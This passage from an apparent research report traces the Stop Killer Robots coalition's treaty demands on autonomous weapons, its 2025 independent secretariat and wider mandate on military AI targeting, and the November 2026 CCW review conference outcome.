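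If the operator had to approve the attack, the drone would be at level 3. Sharkey rejects that level too, but Human Rights Watch describes autonomous weapons as firing without an operator's approval, so this drone would not be an autonomous weapon by that description. The coalition's proposed treaty could still cover it through a general duty to keep meaningful control over any use of force. Without that duty, a government could avoid the treaty by adding an approval button that operators press almost automatically.

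### From one ban to three demands, 2019 to 2021

In March 2019 the campaign was still asking governments at the CCW talks for a "ban treaty". It also wanted the treaty to contain the principle of human control, but gave no rules for weapons that would remain legal (Stop Killer Robots 2019). Docherty's paper of November 2019 included such rules. It proposed a general duty to maintain human control, prohibitions on weapons that are unacceptable by nature, and positive obligations for all other weapons that select and engage targets from sensor data.

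She presented this as a way to achieve the old goal, since the combination would "effectively" ban fully autonomous weapons. Wareham likewise wrote in the February 2020 edition of the kit that the goal was still a pre-emptive ban, as it had been from the beginning. Yet by early April Stop Killer Robots (2020) had published answers to questions about the new combination of prohibitions and positive obligations. Docherty presented both papers on 2 April 2020 at an online forum hosted by Germany, where 63 countries took part.

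The proposed treaty would now also regulate weapons that the campaign did not want to ban. In 2014 Ekelhof and Struyk had described missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome as having minimal human oversight, "if it exists at all", but not as fully autonomous. Under the new proposal, there is no need to settle whether Iron Dome is fully autonomous, because the treaty would cover it and could allow it under rules.

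The other change made the proposal stricter. In 2019 Docherty wrote only that the treaty "could" ban systems that target people. By July 2021 this was a firm demand, and Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) called for a ban even where meaningful human control exists. The coalition argued that systems aimed at certain groups would make mistakes and reproduce prejudice, while systems aimed at everyone in an area would be indiscriminate. It also argued that keeping civilians out of the area would be unreliable and would make them responsible for their own safety. Its precedent was the ban on anti-personnel mines, which also attack people on the basis of a sensor signal. It added that most armed forces would have to change little because they did not yet use such systems widely.

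The coalition would ban weapons whose target profiles describe people, but only regulate those that target vehicles, even though these may kill the people inside. This distinction is hard to defend on moral grounds alone, since it makes little difference to a soldier in a truck. But states can write it into a treaty, and a ban on every sensor-based attack that might kill someone would cover a much larger share of existing weapons.

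The common demand changed between November 2019 and July 2021. Docherty wrote the central draft with her law students, but she cited Moyes for the treaty's broad scope and the ban on targeting people. Human Rights Watch and Harvard supplied the text, and Article 36 supplied much of the structure. Article 36 (2024) takes credit for promoting that structure, and Docherty's footnotes, which do not cite PAX, support the claim. Article 36 also began to guide the campaign's staff in March 2021, which may help to explain why the campaign adopted its rule on targeting people as a demand soon afterwards.

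Human Rights Watch followed the coalition in December 2021. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, which it published with Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), dropped the "could" and listed the ban on targeting people among the treaty's essential elements. That year, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* noted a clear shift in governments' talks towards a similar two-tier structure of prohibitions and regulations, which the International Committee of the Red Cross had also just proposed.

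### Did the groups disagree?

PAX's website now says that it wants a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons and regulation of other autonomous weapons. It does not mention a separate ban on systems that target people. The page refers to a UN resolution of 2024, so it is not simply left over from before 2021. But it is a short introduction for the public, so the omission is weak evidence that PAX opposes this ban, which is a demand of the coalition it helps to govern.

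The groups also worked closely together on their arguments, which differed mostly in emphasis. Docherty and Sharkey both commented on drafts of *Deadly Decisions*, and Docherty's three parts of human control include PAX's demand for information and time as well as Article 36's limits on area and duration.

PAX and Article 36 differed more deeply on whether a person must decide on each target. PAX's booklet required such a decision, as does Sharkey's level 1. Article 36's rules allow a person to activate a weapon within a limited area and time without knowing exactly what it will hit. The Israeli Harpy, which can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours and attack them by itself, does not meet PAX's old requirement, but it might be allowed under Article 36's rules if the user restricted it tightly enough. By accepting regulation for "other autonomous weapons", PAX has moved towards Article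 36's position. The new design made that compromise possible by combining looser rules for attacks on objects with an outright ban on attacks on people.

### Criticism of the ban strategy

Elvira Rosert of the University of Hamburg and Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich published the most detailed criticism of the original strategy in May 2020. Sauer is a member of ICRAC, so the criticism came partly from inside the coalition. Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers and landmines and concluded that it had copied methods that did not suit autonomous weapons.

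Campaigners against landmines could show photographs of people who had lost limbs. Blinding lasers were new, but everyone could imagine going blind. Autonomy causes no characteristic injury, and an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely controlled one. Earlier treaties banned a recognisable category of weapon, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. The name "killer robots" attracted attention but made the problem sound like science fiction. The argument that machines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers was also risky. Rosert and Sauer had pointed out earlier, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, that it implies the weapons become acceptable once they can make that distinction.

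They recommended putting human dignity first and calling for a positive duty of human control instead of a ban. They also advised against leaving the CCW too soon. Only 30 states supported a ban, and no influential government was leading the effort. The convention's text does not require consensus, so campaigners could press for majority voting there.

The criticism about dignity applies more to Human Rights Watch's legal work than to PAX, which six years earlier had put the moral objection first. The coalition was already changing its position on the form of the treaty, and Rosert and Sauer welcomed Docherty's paper as a step in that direction. The paper included the positive duty and kept the prohibitions. The 2021 advisory note then began with dignity and presented the legal problems as additional reasons.

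The coalition kept the option of leaving the CCW. Wareham had defended it in the kit three months before the article appeared, arguing that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions reduced suffering even though major military powers had not joined. The CCW could adopt majority voting only if the states that benefit from consensus agreed to give it up or the other states were willing to overrule them.

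## The move to an independent secretariat and the 2026 review conference

An employee of Human Rights Watch ran the campaign day to day for nine years, until 2021. The coalition did not become independent of its members straight away. By the CCW's review conference that December, its coordinator was Richard Moyes, co-founder of Article 36, whom an Amnesty International press release quoted under that title. Mines Action Canada, which already managed the campaign's money, also handled its personnel.

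### A Swiss association with its own staff

The coalition set up an association under Swiss law in 2023, but it had no money, staff or activities throughout 2024. The association began operating in August 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* describes this as the end of several years of hosting by Mines Action Canada and the start of full legal, administrative and financial autonomy. The accounting firm RSM now keeps the books. Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director since January 2025, came from the International Committee of the Red Cross, not from one of the campaign's members.

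The secretariat is in Geneva, where the CCW meets and where the campaigns against landmines and nuclear weapons also have offices. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* lists five staff and a communications consultant. Of the five staff, only van Rooijen is based in Geneva; three are in London and one is in Ontario.

The association's first accounts show income of about 1.2 million Swiss francs, of which 721,000 came from donations and 478,000 from grants. It spent about 481,000 francs. The largest items were media and communications (111,000), staff (106,000) and support for national programmes (68,000). After adding some financial income, it had a surplus of 735,000 francs.

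These figures cover only August to December 2025, so they do not show what the campaign costs in a normal year. They presumably leave out the cost of sponsoring 19 campaigners to attend UN consultations in New York that May. The new organisation may also have received money that it meant to spend later. Most of the campaign's funding in 2025 came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, which had also handled its donations under the 2018 agreement with Mines Action Canada. The campaign therefore still depends heavily on one channel for its money, although it no longer needs a member to run its office.

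### What was left for PAX and the other committee members

The steering committee now works much like the board of a charity. In 2025 it was responsible for the coalition's governance and strategy, including decisions on membership, small grants and human resources, and it advised the staff on policy. PAX therefore still helps decide what the campaign demands and whom it admits, but paid staff do more of the day-to-day work.

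The committee's membership has changed considerably since 2018. Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee*, a web page from July 2025, lists nine organisations, although its introduction gives the total as ten. By October 2026 the committee had twelve members, the maximum under the 2018 rules.

| Organisations | 2018 | 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAX, Human Rights Watch, Article 36, ICRAC, Mines Action Canada, Amnesty International, SEHLAC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
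| Nobel Women's Initiative, Pugwash, Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, Association for Aid and Relief, Japan | Yes | No | No |
| Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation, Protection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Norwegian People's Aid, Privacy International, Soka Gakkai International | No | No | Yes |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 12 |

PAX is one of five founders still on the committee. The Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation is a Nigerian youth organisation, and Protection is a disarmament group based in Egypt and France. Their arrival partly met the committee's 2018 wish for members from Africa and the Middle East, but the committee has had no national organisation from Asia since the Japanese association left. The coalition grew by 10 per cent in 2025, to 301 organisations in 76 countries.

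The 2018 list also named each organisation's representatives, but the current one does not, so it is unclear whether Miriam Struyk and Daan Kayser still represent PAX. Roos Boer, who was in PAX's delegation to Geneva in 2016, delivered the campaign's statement at the CCW talks on 3 September 2025. PAX therefore still speaks for the coalition in Geneva, but the statement does not show whether Boer holds PAX's seat on the committee.

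Article 36 has the clearest personal link to the secretariat. Elizabeth Minor was an adviser there who helped to develop its ideas, and in 2020 she and Moyes explained its treaty design. She left to become the campaign's head of policy in August 2025, the month the association started work, and is the contact for the campaign's main paper on the 2026 review conference.

The link with ICRAC is harder to establish. The annual report mentions that the *New York Times* quoted Peter Asaro, one of ICRAC's founders, on the war in Ukraine, and calls him "Vice-Chair" without saying of which body. The title could refer to ICRAC itself, so it is not good evidence that Asaro holds an office in the new association.

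### From autonomous weapons to AI that recommends targets

In 2025 the campaign also expanded its mandate beyond autonomous weapons to include AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and, more broadly, the automation of harm by armed forces and groups. A decision-support system may analyse data and recommend whom or what to attack, but it is not an autonomous weapon because a person still gives the order.

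Van Rooijen explained the change by arguing that the lack of rules on military AI was already contributing to serious harm to civilians, and that new norms in neighbouring areas could increase the pressure for a treaty. She described a "pipeline of harm" that starts when someone collects personal data without informed consent. Others may then use the data to control people and finally feed it into algorithms that select them as targets. The campaign calls this reduction of people to data "digital dehumanisation".

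The new mandate soon affected the campaign's work. Late in 2025 it published an interview about the reported use of two Israeli decision-support systems, Lavender and Habsora, in Gaza. It also launched an investor statement with the Italian firm Etica Funds. In February 2026, at an intergovernmental summit on military AI in Spain, Stop Killer Robots (2026) called for laws on military AI instead of the unenforceable guidelines it expected from the meeting. Privacy International's investigations of government surveillance and its suppliers made it a natural addition to the committee for this work.

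This is a marked change from 2013, when the coalition refused to extend its demand to armed drones. The danger, as it was then, is that a broader cause is harder to explain and to put into a treaty. The campaign has limited this danger by keeping its main objective unchanged. Its paper for the 2026 conference mentions military AI in Iran and Gaza as a reason for public alarm but asks for negotiations only on autonomous weapons.

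PAX's public position has moved in a similar direction, though the evidence is thinner. In *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025), PAX wrote that it had long warned against digital dehumanisation in warfare. It was concerned about the growing use of AI as well as about autonomous weapons, and pointed to the consequences in Gaza and Ukraine, but it asked states for a treaty requiring human control over the use of force.

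The campaign's new interest in investors and in the origins of targeting data is close to PAX's earlier approach. The Dutch group had been rating technology companies since 2019, and it works on every stage from the development of weapons and investment in their makers to their use in war.

### Growing support, with the Netherlands missing

Meanwhile, governments had come closer to negotiations. The CCW's expert group was working on the "rolling text", its chair's draft of possible elements for an instrument on autonomous weapons. The group's mandate was to agree on these elements by consensus and report to the 2026 review conference.

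In May 2025, Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) described the talks as helpful but unlikely to produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because of the consensus rule. That month, 96 states attended the first UN meeting in New York devoted to autonomous weapons. In response, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch (2025) urged states to commit to open treaty negotiations before the end of the year.

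In September 2025, Brazil told the CCW talks on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text. Nineteen were European, including Germany, Italy and France, which in 2019 had opposed any new international law on the subject. Four more states joined in November. PAX had spent years documenting how much European governments agreed on, but its own government, the Dutch, was in neither group. The Netherlands also did not sponsor a UN General Assembly resolution that December, which called on the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" and passed with 164 votes in favour.

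In a statement for the campaign, also from September 2025, Boer criticized the latest draft for dropping a general prohibition on systems without meaningful human control and for treating control mainly as a way of complying with existing law. The campaign wanted control to be a principle in its own right, to mark what states find "fundamentally ethically unacceptable". PAX had begun its case in 2014 with a similar moral objection.

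The statement also called a specific ban on systems that target people the only ethically and legally viable response. A PAX staff member presented this demand to governments and PAX published the text on its website, which is fairly good evidence that PAX supports the ban, even though its introductory page on killer robots leaves it out.

Human Rights Watch and the campaign asked for some of the same deletions. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to the words "in addition to their legal obligations" in the part of the text on preventing harm throughout a weapon's life. Its reason was that many states are already required to conduct legal reviews of new weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement from March, also recommended removing these words, on the grounds that the whole text should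 become binding law.

### What the groups asked for in 2026

Stop Killer Robots made its most detailed request in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), published in August. It asked the review conference for a mandate to negotiate a new CCW protocol on autonomous weapons within one year. By its count, 130 countries supported a legally binding instrument, and more than 70 were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

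It also proposed a way round the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the convention, any state or group of states can send the UN secretary-general a written proposal for a new protocol. The secretary-general then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority of at least 65 parties agrees, a negotiating conference follows, which states outside the convention can also attend. The 70 or so states that were ready to negotiate included 66 parties, one more than necessary. But a government that accepts the text as a starting point may still be unwilling to override Russia or the United States.

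Bonnie Docherty set out the position of Human Rights Watch at the expert group's final session on 1 September. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), she urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or make it stronger, and then to approve negotiations in November. She wanted to keep its main requirements for human control:

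- a responsible chain of command that can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical
- limits on the types of target, area, duration, scale and number of attacks
- a guarantee that only a human can change the system's targets or mission
- the ability to deactivate the weapon

Docherty also wanted references to human rights law and a ban on systems that target people, but said that these could wait for the negotiations. The campaign likewise still wanted the ban but did not make it a condition for starting negotiations. The tactic made sense, since an argument over the most contested rule could have prevented them from beginning.

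The expert group adopted a final text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described it as a sufficient basis for negotiations, though it did not reflect all the progress states had made. In the week before the review conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. As members of the steering committee, PAX, Article 36 and ICRAC shared responsibility for the campaign's request.

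### The outcome of 21 November

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations. Belgium's participation is consistent with its parliament's 2018 motion, although there were several other influences in the eight years between the two. Halfway through the week, the campaign published its latest count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This was lower than August's figure of 130, which must have included countries outside the 128-member convention.

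The talks ran through the last night and ended early on Saturday, 21 November. States agreed to spend two years drawing up an instrument on autonomous weapons, but left its legal force undecided. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says they agreed to "elaborate" the instrument by 2028. Imogen Foulkes (2026) reported for NPR that the resulting rules could be legally binding or optional.

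Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, said that states would now have to work out which weapons international humanitarian law could ban and which they should regulate. The new task therefore keeps the groups' preferred structure of prohibitions and regulations. It also goes a little further than the expert group's previous task, which was only to agree on elements of an instrument. But the campaign had asked for negotiations on binding law within a year, and it did not get a commitment to negotiate or a timetable.

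The consensus rule had the effect the campaign had predicted in May 2025. According to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations. The United States also opposed a mandate for binding law, and activists blamed both countries for the weaker wording.

The campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate" that did not genuinely open the way to a binding instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could view it favourably or unfavourably. Neither the Associated Press nor The Brussels Times quoted PAX, Article 36 or ICRAC separately. Reporters may simply have gone to the coalition for comment, and the coverage does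 not show that the three groups fully agreed with the coalition's verdict.

After the previous review conference, in 2021, Amnesty International wanted committed states to start a process outside the CCW. In its August 2026 paper, the campaign also treated the choice of forum as less important than starting negotiations. Supporters of a treaty can still use Article 8, since it requires only a written proposal and a majority. But governments that have just accepted two more years of drafting may want to see the result before they join a rival process.
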